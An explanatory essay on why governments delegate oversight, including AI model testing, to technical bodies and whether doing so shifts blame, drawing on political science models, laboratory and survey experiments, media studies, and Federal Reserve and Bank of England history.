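# Blame avoidance when governments delegate AI oversight to technical bodies

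## Why politicians hand decisions to technical bodies

Elected politicians leave many technical matters to specialist bodies. Central banks set interest rates, medicines agencies decide which drugs companies may sell, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. One reason political scientists and economists give for this is that a politician who hands a matter over has someone else to blame if it goes badly.

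Take an imagined case. A government institute spends two weeks testing a new AI model and sends the developer a report on its weaknesses. The developer fixes some of them and releases the model. Five months later a criminal gang uses it to disable the computers of a dozen hospitals, and the technology minister has to explain to parliament how this could happen. The minister replies that the government's own experts had examined the model. The reply is true, and it turns attention towards the institute, even though the institute had no power to stop the release. (Nor did the minister, since parliament had never passed a law to that effect.)

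Delegation means giving another body the authority to decide, or the task of advising or testing, while keeping the power to change the arrangement. In the hospital case, the minister delegated only the testing, and the decision to release was always the company's.

A technical body is a public or private organisation that is given an oversight task because of its expertise. An evaluator is a technical body that tests AI models and reports on them but has no power to stop their release. A regulator has legal power to demand information, set conditions, and impose fines or bans. Medicines agencies are regulators because a company needs their approval to sell a new drug. Such an agency can make a release error by allowing a product that turns out to be harmful, or a delay error by holding back one that would have done more good than harm. An evaluator can miss a danger. Strictly speaking, it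 can't make either error, because it doesn't decide what is released, but it may still get the blame.

Blame means holding someone responsible for a bad outcome and wanting them to lose votes, office or reputation for it. Credit is the corresponding judgement about a good outcome, and credit claiming is taking credit in public, including for what another body achieved. Blame avoidance is acting to reduce the blame one expects for a bad outcome, even if policy suffers. The minister who blames the institute is blame shifting, which means moving blame to another identifiable body. If the minister had instead told parliament that the developer, the institute, the cybersecurity agency and the hospitals each had a part in the matter, that would be blame obfuscation, which means making it unclear who is responsible so that each party receives less blame.

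### Why blame weighs more than credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the political scientist Kent Weaver (1986) argued that politicians are motivated primarily by the desire to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and only secondarily by the hope of credit for popular ones. He argued this because voters have what he called a negativity bias, which makes them more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. On this account, a reform that leaves a thousand households £500 better off and another thousand £500 worse off loses votes overall, even though the gains and losses are equal. Politicians therefore have a reason to give risky decisions away, despite also giving up the credit for any success.

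Politicians have reasons to avoid blame besides keeping their seats. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, point out that blame also threatens a politician's policy goals, reputation and legacy. They quote Weaver's reason for putting survival first: "Those who fail to avoid blame are likely to find themselves unemployed."

Politicians can use some of the strategies on Weaver's list without involving another body. They can keep an issue off the agenda, or "jump on the bandwagon" by defecting to the popular side. Other strategies need someone else to share or take the blame. Passing the buck means getting another body to take the decision. Scapegoating means finding someone to blame for a decision that has already gone wrong, and "circling the wagons" means spreading responsibility over as many policymakers as possible, which is close to blame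 obfuscation. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver (2013) later identified central banks, independent regulatory agencies and temporary commissions as bodies to which politicians could pass the buck.

Blame avoidance may not be the primary motive, though. Ministers also claim credit for new institutes by opening them with speeches and photographs. The same institute can bring a minister credit when it opens and protect the minister from blame three years later, so its existence doesn't show which the minister wanted.

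### Where delegation fits among the strategies

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, gave the field its standard classification. Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, distinguish three families of strategy:

- Presentational strategies work on what the public thinks, through spin, excuses and justifications.
- Policy strategies work on the content of a policy, for instance by adopting a fixed rule that leaves the officeholder no discretion to criticise.
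- Agency strategies work on who formally holds responsibility. Delegation belongs here. ("Agency" refers to who acts, and has nothing to do with government agencies as such.)

The families differ in timing. Agency and policy strategies have to be in place before the failure. Once newspapers are covering it heavily, an officeholder has little left except presentation. In the hospital case, setting up the institute years earlier was an agency strategy, if anyone was thinking about blame at the time. A law allowing the sale of any model that passed a fixed test would have been a policy strategy. The reply in parliament is presentation, and it is a better reply because the institute exists.

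Hinterleitner and Sager argue that delegating in advance gives officeholders more options when they are blamed. Their example is early parole, where the officials who decide whether to release potentially dangerous prisoners often rely on expert commissions to back up decisions for which the officials bear political responsibility. The commission advises and the official decides, so the commission resembles an AI evaluator more than a central bank does. Hinterleitner and Sager also note that an officeholder must foresee the danger and have the formal authority to delegate the task, and that some tasks cannot be delegated.

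After studying two failures of school examinations, in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002, Hood and colleagues doubted that delegation protects ministers in parliamentary systems from criticism over operational failures. In England, the chair of the public body in charge of exam standards left first, and the education secretary resigned four weeks later. Open deflection may even reduce support. In survey experiments by Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more support than those who deflected it. Hood argues in *The Blame Game* that blame can also be useful, because it can help to pin down responsibility.

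### Why a legislature would give power away

Congress has given wide powers to agencies for more than a century, even though the framers of the American constitution expected every branch of government to seek power, and the legislature most of all. *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation* (Postell, 2019) describes the older explanation, known as the "abdication hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, members of Congress care more about re-election than about controlling policy, so they give up control when doing so helps them get re-elected.

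Much of the reasoning comes from the political scientist Morris Fiorina. *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (Fiorina, 1982) asked why Congress often regulates through an agency when it could write a specific law and leave enforcement to the courts. One answer is that legislators want to avoid the political damage of regulating directly. A specific law identifies who must pay for the regulation, whereas a vague one lets legislators promise something popular and leave an agency to decide later who pays and impose the costs. Voters who object to those costs then blame the agency.

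According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, legislators took credit for promising healthy air under the American Clean Air Act and left the specifics to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency found that it could not meet the statutory deadlines without measures such as taking most cars off the road in Southern California. Legislators then blamed it both for missing the deadlines and for the burdens it imposed. This is an advocate's account, and it leaves open whether legislators foresaw the outcome when they voted. Fiorina's survey was more cautious. It listed avoiding political damage as one of four considerations, alongside a belief that agencies work better, ideologies favourable to administrators, and uncertainty about how regulation would turn out, and he drew no firm conclusion among them.

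Postell objects to the abdication hypothesis because legislators keep trying to influence agencies after delegating to them, and agencies often respond. Legislators also plan for influence when they delegate, for instance by requiring an agency to publish draft rules and take comments seriously, which gives favoured groups a way to influence the rules. Congress delegates broadly when an ally holds the presidency, but narrowly, and to officers the president cannot easily control, when an opponent does. A desire to avoid blame would explain little of this behaviour on its own.

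Still, the objection weakens the blame account less than it first appears to, because a legislator can want influence over an agency and also want voters to see its decisions as the agency's own. Postell's evidence does rule out the cruder view that politicians hand a matter over and forget about it.

### Risky tasks go, redistributive tasks stay

If blame drives delegation, politicians ought to delegate some tasks and hold on to others. The economists Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, built a model to work out which. It has a politician who wants re-election and a bureaucrat who wants to look competent, for the sake of a later career or a place in history. The result of a task is

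y = θ + a,

where θ is the ability of whoever performs it and a is their effort. Nobody knows θ beforehand, the politician included. Voters see the results, know who does what, and hold the politician responsible only for the tasks the politician has kept.

If voters don't mind risk, delegation has no effect on the election, and the incumbent wins with probability one half whatever happens. Voters may dislike how the incumbent has divided the tasks, but they expect the challenger to divide them the same way, so they gain nothing by voting the incumbent out. The incumbent is therefore free to keep tasks that bring private advantages and delegate tasks that are hard work.

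The scapegoat motive for delegating arises when voters dislike risk. They know something about the incumbent and nothing about the challenger, which favours the incumbent. In an invented example, a challenger is equally likely to deliver 4 or 16, an average of 10, and a voter's satisfaction is the square root of the amount delivered. The challenger offers an average satisfaction of (2 + 4)/2 = 3. An incumbent who is sure to deliver 9.5 offers about 3.08 and wins the vote, despite being slightly below average.

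That advantage depends on voters being able to infer ability from results. If luck also affects one of the tasks, then y = θ + a + ε, where ε is a random shock that voters cannot see. A politician who keeps this task makes their ability harder to judge and loses part of the advantage, but can preserve it by keeping the safe task and delegating the risky one to the bureaucrat. The politician then has to work harder, because results reveal ability more clearly. Alesina and Tabellini therefore present the result as a trade-off between votes and ease, which implies that politicians tend to delegate risky tasks but will not always do so.

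The model's result is clearer for redistribution, which politicians never delegate because it helps them stay in office. Suppose the task is to divide a cake among three voters, and a candidate needs two of them to win. The incumbent gives two voters half each. Those two expect only a third each from the challenger, whose promises they have no reason to trust. The incumbent can therefore win with a cake only two-thirds the size of the challenger's, since half of the smaller cake equals a third of the larger one. Alesina and Tabellini see the same pattern in practice, where independent central banks run monetary policy while politicians keep control of taxes and spending.

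Two of the model's conditions matter for AI. The politician escapes the risk only if delegation is complete, so that the independent body is responsible for any failure, and if voters know who decided. AI testing institutes evaluate but don't make decisions, so applying the result to them is a rather strained inference. It would fit a regulator with power to license AI models much better.

### Expertise, workload and commitment

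The simplest rival explanation to blame avoidance is that politicians lack expertise. Finding out whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists and machine-learning engineers, and few ministers are either. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2007) considered what would be best for voters rather than for politicians, and found that an independent bureaucrat is preferable for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort. By that standard, a government would want experts to test AI models even if ministers had no fear of blame.

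Workload is a related reason. Specific laws take time to draft and negotiate, and a legislature's time is limited. Fiorina thought scholars accepted this explanation too readily, since politicians find the time and master the complexity when they have an incentive to. Tax codes lend him some support, but they show only that legislators can go into detail on a subject they care about. A legislature that did so for every chemical, drug and AI model would have little time for anything else.

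Economists tend to favour credible commitment as the explanation, above all for central banks. It means limiting one's own freedom to break a promise so that others believe it. A government may sincerely promise low inflation and then be tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. Firms and workers foresee this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the promise fails. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and one remedy is to hand the decision to someone who does not face the election. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, an earlier version of their work on voters' interests, Alesina and Tabellini (2003) also favour bureaucrats where time inconsistency is a problem.

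A commitment has to be hard to undo. It helps if the head of the body has removal protection, a rule that allows dismissal only for stated causes. An override, a formal power of ministers or legislators to set aside the body's decision or advice, weakens the commitment. A government might want developers and the public to believe that it won't soften an AI test result when a national champion complains, though this is again inference.

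Alesina and Tabellini make a good objection to the view that governments delegate only to commit themselves to a policy. Politicians face the same temptations in fiscal policy as in monetary policy, and probably worse ones, yet governments rarely delegate fiscal policy. They argue that politicians keep control of it because it helps them build vote-winning coalitions. But in their 2003 paper, they also found that politicians *should* handle conflicts over redistribution among large groups, which would make leaving taxes to elected officials good practice. By 2007 they judged the best arrangement for redistributive tasks ambiguous. The pattern therefore fits the theory that politicians delegate out of self-interest, but it doesn't rule out that they delegate when it serves the public.

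The explanations differ in what they require. Delegation works as a commitment only if ministers really give up control. Delegation for expertise requires only competent people, who can work inside a ministry. To shift blame, ministers need the public to see the body as responsible, whatever powers they have quietly kept. Motives can also change after a body is founded. Mitchell, in *Principals, agents, and passing the buck*, describes how Volkswagen's American chief blamed a couple of software engineers after investigators uncovered the company's cheating on emissions tests. The company had hired them to write code and only later used them to take the blame. A minister could likewise blame an institute that an earlier government founded purely for its expertise.

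### A rule for the blame motive

A simple rule puts the blame motive into one line. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. A politician delegates when

p × s × B > C,

where p is the chance of visible harm, B the blame for that harm, s the share of the blame that delegation removes, and C the credit and control that the politician gives up.

Suppose p = 0.1, B = 100 and C = 3. The politician expects 0.1 × 100 = 10 units of blame. If delegation removes 40 per cent of it (s = 0.4), the gain is 4, which exceeds C, so the politician delegates. If s = 0.2, the gain is 2 and the politician keeps the task. The break-even point is s = 0.3, so a moderate mistake about how much blame delegation removes is enough to reverse the decision.

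C matters as much as s. A minister who commissions tests from an evaluator gives up far less control than one who creates a regulator. If C falls to 1, delegation is worthwhile once s exceeds 0.1, even though it deflects little blame.

The rule leaves out expertise and commitment. If V is their combined value to the politician, the condition becomes p × s × B + V > C. With the original numbers, any V above 1 is enough for delegation when s = 0.2, and any V above 3 is enough when s = 0, meaning that no blame moves. The fact that a government has delegated something is therefore weak evidence about blame. The powers that politicians hand over or keep, and what they say about the body after a failure, are better evidence.

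AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed within about a year.

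## Does handing over a decision shift the blame? Experiments and media studies

Whether an AI institute would draw blame away from ministers depends on how people divide blame between a politician and the body that did the work. In the p × s × B rule, s is the share of blame that delegation removes. Economists have measured something close to s in laboratory games, and political scientists have looked for it in surveys and newspapers. Their estimates range from about 70 per cent to zero. The studies concern money, roads, banks and borders, so any application to AI oversight is inference.

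### Punishing the player who decides

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. Player A chooses between two ways to divide 20 points. The fair split gives everybody 5. The unfair split gives 9 each to A and player B, and 1 each to the other two players, the receivers. A can also hand the choice to B, who cannot refuse. B knows nothing that A doesn't and gains just as much from the unfair split, so the usual reasons for delegating are absent.

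A randomly chosen receiver can then pay 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the other players, in any combination. After an unfair split, the receiver has only that 1 point.

In the main version, with 144 participants, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A when A chose the unfair split. When A delegated and B chose it, they took 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. Delegation cut A's punishment by 69 per cent, but the total taken from A and B hardly changed (5.02 points without delegation, 5.27 with it), so the blame shifted to B.

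Avoiding punishment was also a strong motive for delegating. The share of A players who delegated was 17 per cent when receivers could not punish anyone and 56 per cent when they could. A players who delegated could also expect more points (5.93) than those who chose the fair split (4.80) or the unfair one (4.73). In a further version, 96 people played ten rounds in changing groups. Receivers continued to spare A players, and the rate of delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

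Bartling and Fischbacher explain who gets punished with a measure of responsibility. A player is responsible to the extent that their move made the unfair split more likely. Let α be the share of A players whom receivers expect to choose the unfair split directly, δ the share they expect to delegate, and β the share of B players they expect to choose unfairly. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is α + δβ. Delegating changes it to β, and B's unfair choice raises it to 1. If delegating raised the probability, A's share of the responsibility is

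(β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ),

and B has the rest. If it didn't, B is fully responsible.

If receivers expect α = 0.2, δ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the probability of an unfair outcome starts at 0.45. A raises it to 0.5 by delegating, and B raises it to 1 by choosing unfairly, so A bears about 9 per cent of the responsibility. If receivers instead expect nine in ten B players to choose unfairly, the probability starts at 0.65 and A raises it to 0.9 by delegating, which leaves A with 71 per cent. If voters reason in the same way, a minister who gives a task to a body that everyone expects to fail will keep most of the blame.

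The measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or on intentions, but it did not fit every result. In another version, A could delegate only to a die, which had a 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair split. A die cannot be responsible for anything, so A should have borne the full punishment. But receivers took about a third fewer points from A when the die produced the unfair split (2.98) than when A chose it directly (4.64).

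Delegation has a price in credit, however. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, ran the same game online with American students and let receivers hand out rewards. A players who chose the fair split themselves received more than those whose delegate chose it. (The same team also repeated the punishment version and found the original pattern.)

### Blaming a body that had no choice

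An AI evaluator cannot stop a release, so it matters whether blame also moves to a body without power. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, changed the game so that the intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits, which meant that A ruled out a fair result by delegating. Receivers still punished A less than when A chose an unfair split directly, and they punished the intermediary more. They did not punish the intermediary more when all it could do was start a random draw. The intermediary seems to have attracted blame because it had some choice, even though both options were unfair.

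A weakness of these games is that they measure blame indirectly. Researchers interpret taking points from another participant as blame, although nobody has asked the participants whether an unequal split is wrong. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, raised this objection and instead had participants read short scenarios in which a legislature either brought about an outcome itself or delegated to an administrative agency, then rate how blameworthy each was. Participants blamed the legislators significantly less after delegation, even when the agency was effectively powerless to change the outcome.

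Hill's experiment is probably the closest to the imagined hospital attack. However, the legislators in it were the source of the outcome whether or not they used an agency, whereas an AI company decides for itself to release a model.

Having someone else announce a decision can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott (2018) had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce an unfair split. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson made the announcement. They attributed this to how spokespersons delivered the message. A minister who has made a decision may therefore gain little by having an expert announce it.

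### Potholes and bank rescues

Surveys about public services find much smaller effects. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly damaged streets in an imaginary place called Normaltown. Participants rated the streets 8.6 out of 100 on average, so they agreed that the service had failed. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups of 250, gave each group a different description of who managed the repairs, and asked how much they blamed the local politicians, from 0 to 100.

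| What participants read about the repairs | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed them | 75.4 |
| Politicians managed them | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the local government managed them | 76.4 |
| A private contractor managed them | 77.9 |

Compared with politicians managing the repairs, the in-house unit lowered blame by 4.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8). The contractor lowered it by 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so these results don't show that an in-house unit protects politicians better than a contractor does. Neither arrangement brought blame below its level among people who had read nothing about the matter. The clearest result is that politicians harm themselves by advertising their own part in a service that then fails.

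Later work makes the finding on contractors look even weaker. Walker, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, in the original Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. This time contracting out did reduce blame, though the effects were typically smaller in East Asia. Marvel and Girth (2015) found mixed support for the idea that politicians receive less blame when a contractor provides the service, or when more links separate them from the provider. In an experiment by Piatak and colleagues, participants blamed the failure of a local service on whoever provided it directly.

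Bank supervision is more like AI oversight, because it is technical, most voters know little about it, and failures are rare and expensive. After the banking crisis of 2010–12, European governments gave the EU the power to supervise their largest banks. In *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025) asked whether this protects national governments from blame when a bank fails. In the summer of 2024, they ran a conjoint experiment in which 1,724 people in Germany chose between invented political parties, shown in pairs. The parties' nine features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately. These included whether the party was in government, whether the EU or the German authority supervised the banks, and whether taxpayers had paid for a bank rescue.

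Sadeh and colleagues did not find that EU supervision reduced the support governing parties lost after a taxpayer-funded rescue, as it would have if delegation shifted blame. The estimated loss was slightly larger under EU supervision, but the difference was not statistically significant, so their broader claim that EU supervision makes matters worse for governments holds at best for some groups, such as Eurosceptic governing parties. They also write that governing parties lose 12 to 18 per cent of their support after a rescue, but those figures match the raw coefficients of a probit regression (a statistical model for yes-or-no choices), which are not percentages. A coefficient of 0.12 to 0.18 means a fall of at most about 5 to 7 percentage points.

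The German result is also less damaging to the theory than it looks. Germany already had an independent bank regulator, BaFin, so the experiment compared one independent body with another rather than with a minister. This can't be the whole explanation, since about three-quarters of the responses came from people who did not know that BaFin was independent, and EU supervision did not protect governments among them either. A more serious problem is that participants punished large governing parties less for a rescue than they punished other parties, so the government had little blame to shift.

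### Shifting and obfuscation in the newspapers

Experiments of this kind measure how much people blame a politician once they are thinking about the failure. They don't test whether delegation keeps the failure out of public argument altogether. In *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation*, Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues (2023) tested the two effects separately by counting press statements that held someone responsible for a disputed EU policy. They searched seven newspapers, two each from Germany, France and Austria plus the *Guardian*, for the twelve months after each change in who did the work, and found 424 statements in 348 articles.

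One study used the rescue of indebted eurozone countries to test the expectation that blame shifts when governments move a task to a more independent body, because a government can plausibly deny responsibility for what it doesn't control. From May 2010 governments relied on rescue funds they controlled, and from July 2012 they relied more on the independent European Central Bank. The number of blaming statements fell from 112 to 89, which was not a significant change. But the share aimed at national governments dropped from 62 to 34 per cent, while the share aimed at the central bank rose from 8 to 43 per cent.

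The researchers expected blame to be obfuscated when governments moved a task to an external body, such as a private organisation or a foreign government, because journalists and opposition parties watch such bodies less closely. They tested this on control of the Mediterranean border, where EU governments first relied on Frontex, the EU's border agency, and from 2017 increasingly on the Libyan coast guard. Blaming statements in the press fell from 164 to 59. The share aimed at EU governments barely moved, from 38 to 31 per cent, so governments benefited because the press blamed everyone less.

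These are before-and-after comparisons, and both crises eased over time. Complaints about how governments treated people crossing the sea could have fallen because fewer people were crossing. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues reply that the pressure fell in both cases, but the number of statements fell sharply in only one. That is a fair point, though the two crises may not have eased to the same extent. Many of the statements against the central bank also came from government officials, including Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble. The count therefore combines attempts to shift blame with signs that the attempts worked, and neither shows that voters changed their minds.

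By this reasoning, an AI institute inside a ministry would protect ministers less than an independent regulator would. A private testing company would protect them in a different way, because fewer people would be watching it.

### Why the results differ

The Zurich game and the surveys differ partly because everyone in the game knows the rules and receivers know who made the choice, while voters rarely have this information. In *Discounting Accountability*, a review of American research, Stephanopoulos concludes that most voters know little about which institution is in charge of which policy and tend to blame the party they already oppose. Voters do hold a president more responsible for an agency when the media tell them that the president has more influence over it. A body's independence can therefore help a politician only if people hear about it, and in Normaltown hearing about the arrangements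 brought no benefit over hearing nothing.

How fully a decision is handed over also matters. In the game, A has no part in the decision after delegating it. In Normaltown, every participant read that the politicians funded the service, so the politicians were still partly responsible whoever managed the repairs. The politicians also had less blame to shift, because nobody created the potholes deliberately, whereas a player who takes points from others does so on purpose.

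Trust in the body that takes over is another likely reason. James and colleagues cite a poll in which 40 per cent of people were concerned about private companies' involvement in public services, against 27 per cent for charities and voluntary organisations. Someone who distrusts contractors may blame the politician for choosing one. Distrust would also explain why EU supervision seemed to hurt Eurosceptic parties most. People may also hold public bodies responsible for preventing harm, whoever causes it. *Public Accountability beyond Institutional Control*, a study of 1,652 Swiss citizens, examines why people blame public institutions for crises that private firms cause, a question that an AI company's failure would also raise. The study considers what people expect of an institution as well as how much control they think it had.

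Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which acting through an intermediary reduced the punishment even though only the original decision maker could be punished. This is relevant to regulators because voters can't vote them out of office, whereas receivers in the game can punish B. Anger at a regulator might therefore end up with the politician, but Coffman's result suggests that this difference matters less than it seems to.

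### How much blame moves, and how much politicians think moves

The Zurich game gives rough estimates of s of about 0.7 for delegation to a person and 0.36 for delegation to a die. The share of press blame aimed at governments over the eurozone rescues fell by about 45 per cent, so s would be roughly 0.45 if delegation caused the whole change. The in-house unit in Normaltown gives 0.05, and EU bank supervision gives an estimate indistinguishable from zero. Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they measure different things. The surveys deserve more weight for predicting elections, since they ask citizens about politicians, while the game is better read as an upper limit for a complete handover that everybody can see. For an AI evaluator that few voters have heard of and that decides nothing, a value near the bottom of the range seems more likely, although Hill's result makes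 this less certain.

Politicians act on their estimate of s, which may well be wrong. Players in the repeated game saw the results of delegating within minutes and could adjust, but a minister may see only one serious failure in a career. In *The politics of distributing blame and credit*, Schonhage, Baekgaard and Geys (2024) surveyed 1,073 Norwegian local politicians and found them keen to hold higher levels of government responsible for bad results in primary schools, especially when another party controlled those levels. Voters may or may not accept such explanations.

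A minister may therefore delegate to avoid blame even when s is low. In the invented example used earlier, the minister expects 10 units of blame and gives up 3 units of credit and control by delegating. A minister who believes that s is 0.5 expects to avoid 5 units of blame, and so delegates. If s is actually 0.05, the minister avoids only half a unit but still gives up the 3.

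## Central banks: independence that politicians both use and attack

Delegation should be most likely to protect politicians from blame in monetary policy. A central bank, unlike an AI evaluator, makes the decision itself, and newspapers attribute each change in interest rates to the bank. Politicians who fear blame also have good reason to let the bank raise rates, because higher rates hurt identifiable people, such as builders and home buyers, long before they lower inflation for everyone else.

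The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, has a board of seven governors. The president appoints them for fourteen-year terms with the Senate's consent, and can remove them only "for cause". The governors and five presidents of regional reserve banks vote on interest rates as the Federal Open Market Committee. The Fed pays its own costs out of its income, so Congress doesn't vote on its budget. But all of this rests on ordinary laws, which Congress can amend.

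### Volcker's recession

In 1979, with inflation high and growth slow, President Jimmy Carter moved the Fed's chairman, William Miller, to the Treasury and replaced him with Paul Volcker. *Volcker's Announcement of Anti-Inflation Measures* (Medley) describes Miller's move as part of a larger cabinet shake-up. Volcker called a special meeting of the Fed's policy committee on Saturday 6 October and announced a new method of conducting monetary policy the same day.

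The method concerned reserves, the money that banks must hold against their customers' deposits. The Fed had previously set a target for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans of reserves, and supplied whatever reserves kept the rate there. Now it set the quantity of reserves and let the rate move. Suppose banks must hold $10 for every $100 of deposits, and the Fed supplies $100 of reserves because it wants deposits of $1,000. If deposits grow to $1,050, banks need $105. The Fed would previously have supplied the missing $5, but now it left banks to bid against each other, or borrow from the Fed, until the rate rose enough to slow their lending.

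This had a political advantage. Fed officials could say that they controlled the quantity of money and that the market set interest rates. In Hood and colleagues' terms, this was a policy strategy, used here by the technical body itself to avoid blame. The sociologist Greta Krippner, in her 2011 book *Capitalizing on Crisis*, argues that this protection from blame was part of the method's appeal. Many economists also sincerely believed that controlling money was the way to control inflation. Volcker tolerated deviations from the money targets, and the committee abandoned the method in October 1982.

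The federal funds rate averaged 11.2 per cent in 1979 and peaked at 20 per cent in June 1981, according to *The Volcker Mistake*, a post on an investors' forum. Unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982. Inflation fell from 13.6 per cent in 1980 to 3.2 per cent by 1983, according to *Princeton Alumni Weekly*, the magazine of Volcker's old university. Indebted farmers drove their tractors to Washington and blockaded the Fed's headquarters, and builders mailed Volcker timber they couldn't use because they had no houses to build.

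Politicians mostly complained. In an interview with Financial History (2020), Volcker said he had told Miller of his plan on the way to an International Monetary Fund meeting. Carter let the plan go ahead, then publicly criticised the Fed's high interest rates a month before the 1980 election, which he lost. His successor, Ronald Reagan, generally left the criticism to others, including his treasury secretary. In Congress, Representative Henry González called for Volcker's impeachment, and in 1982 the Senate Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, introduced a bill to make the Fed lower interest rates, but neither effort succeeded.

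Reagan reappointed Volcker in 1983. By Volcker's account, he heard nothing for a couple of weeks, until someone at the White House called on a Saturday morning to say that the president would announce the reappointment on the radio that day. A year later, Reagan claimed credit for the Fed's work when his best-known campaign advertisement promoted lower interest rates and lower inflation.

Voters still punished the politicians. Carter was defeated, and Reagan's party lost more than two dozen House seats in November 1982, when unemployment was near its peak. The Fed's independence may have reduced those losses, but it clearly didn't remove all the blame.

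### Kane's scapegoat and the cycle of reform

In a series of papers in the 1970s and 1980s, the economist Edward Kane argued that Congress left the Fed independent, despite its anger, because politicians find the Fed useful as a scapegoat. When interest rates or unemployment rise, they can denounce the Fed to their voters, who will believe them only if the Fed seems to act on its own. Kane saw independence as part of a bargain in which Fed officials put up with abuse in return for long terms and freedom from annual budget fights.

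Kane's account explains why Congress often threatened the Fed during the Volcker years but rarely legislated. Byrd's bill would have made Congress visibly responsible for interest rates, so voters would have known to blame it if inflation had then surged. Legislators could berate the chairman at a hearing without taking that risk.

But inaction is weak evidence of a motive. American legislation has to pass two chambers and usually needs the president's signature, so most bills fail whether or not anyone is protecting a scapegoat. Many legislators also thought that inflation had to come down and that this would require a recession, so they would have left the Fed alone even if they hadn't wanted a scapegoat.

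In the Mercatus Center's *Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel on Fed History*, Binder, a political scientist, and Spindel, an investment manager, discuss their book *The Myth of Independence*, which traces a recurring cycle. An economic crisis leads voters to blame politicians, who blame the Fed. Congress then amends the law, tending to give the Fed both more power and more scrutiny.

After the financial crisis of 2008, legislators of both parties attacked the Fed for failing to supervise banks and for rescuing some of them. Congress nevertheless gave the Fed more authority in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which let it supervise large nonbank financial firms that a council of regulators judged a threat to the financial system. The act also ordered an audit of the Fed's emergency lending during the crisis and required the treasury secretary's approval for such lending in future.

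If Congress had responded to the Fed's alleged failures by taking tasks away rather than giving it more power, it would have had to assign those tasks to someone else or answer for them itself. The scrutiny also helps legislators, since audits and hearings supply material for the next round of criticism. Binder and Spindel's history therefore fits Kane's idea of the Fed as a scapegoat, except that Congress keeps revising the Fed's powers and oversight rather than simply leaving it alone.

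The criticism can damage a central bank. After the crisis, the Fed bought bonds on a huge scale once interest rates were close to zero, among other unconventional policies. Brookings (2016) concluded that these policies had reduced the Fed's political support, which weakened the recovery and raised doubts about whether it could fight the next recession. On this view, the Fed's power depends on the support of elected officials, so a politician who blames it after one crisis may leave it less able to deal with another.

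The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Origins of the Modern Era of the Federal Reserve*, which reviews Binder and Spindel's book among others, opens with the contention that the Fed's actions no longer matter to the broad measures of the American economy. Few economists would go that far. But even if the claim were true, politicians could still use the Fed as a scapegoat, because participants in Oexl and Grossman's game punished an intermediary who could not have produced a fair result.

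### How often politicians lean on central banks

The United States is only one country, and its disputes are unusually public. The economist Carola Binder (not Sarah Binder) looked more widely in her 2021 paper *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, which covers 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. She used the country reports that two business-intelligence firms regularly write for their clients, and recorded whether each report described the government as pressing the central bank over its policy. In a typical year, about one in ten central banks was reported to be under pressure, nearly always to keep policy looser than the bank wanted. Central banks with strong legal independence were pressured too.

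These rates probably understate how often politicians press central banks, because analysts writing country reports will miss a finance minister's private telephone calls. They also don't separate two kinds of pressure. A minister may press for lower interest rates in order to get them, or may do so in public, expecting to be refused and losing nothing by it, so that voters blame the bank for high rates.

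Politicians consistently press for looser money, which is some evidence of their motives. They would have no reason to do so if they wanted only to limit their own temptation to stimulate the economy. The theory of time inconsistency predicts this pattern.

### Sunak's promise

A politician can also claim the central bank's task as their own. In January 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made halving inflation within the year the first of his five pledges to voters. Keeping inflation down was the Bank of England's job. The Bank had set interest rates independently since 1997, subject to a Treasury reserve power that no government had used.

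Consumer prices had risen by 10.7 per cent in the year to the last quarter of 2022. By October 2023 inflation was 4.6 per cent, and Sunak announced that he had kept his promise. The Bank had raised its interest rate from 3.5 to 5.25 per cent over that period. Energy prices also helped, because the steep increases of 2022 dropped out of the annual comparison. The government played a smaller part, though it could fairly say that it had avoided adding to inflation through tax cuts or extra spending.

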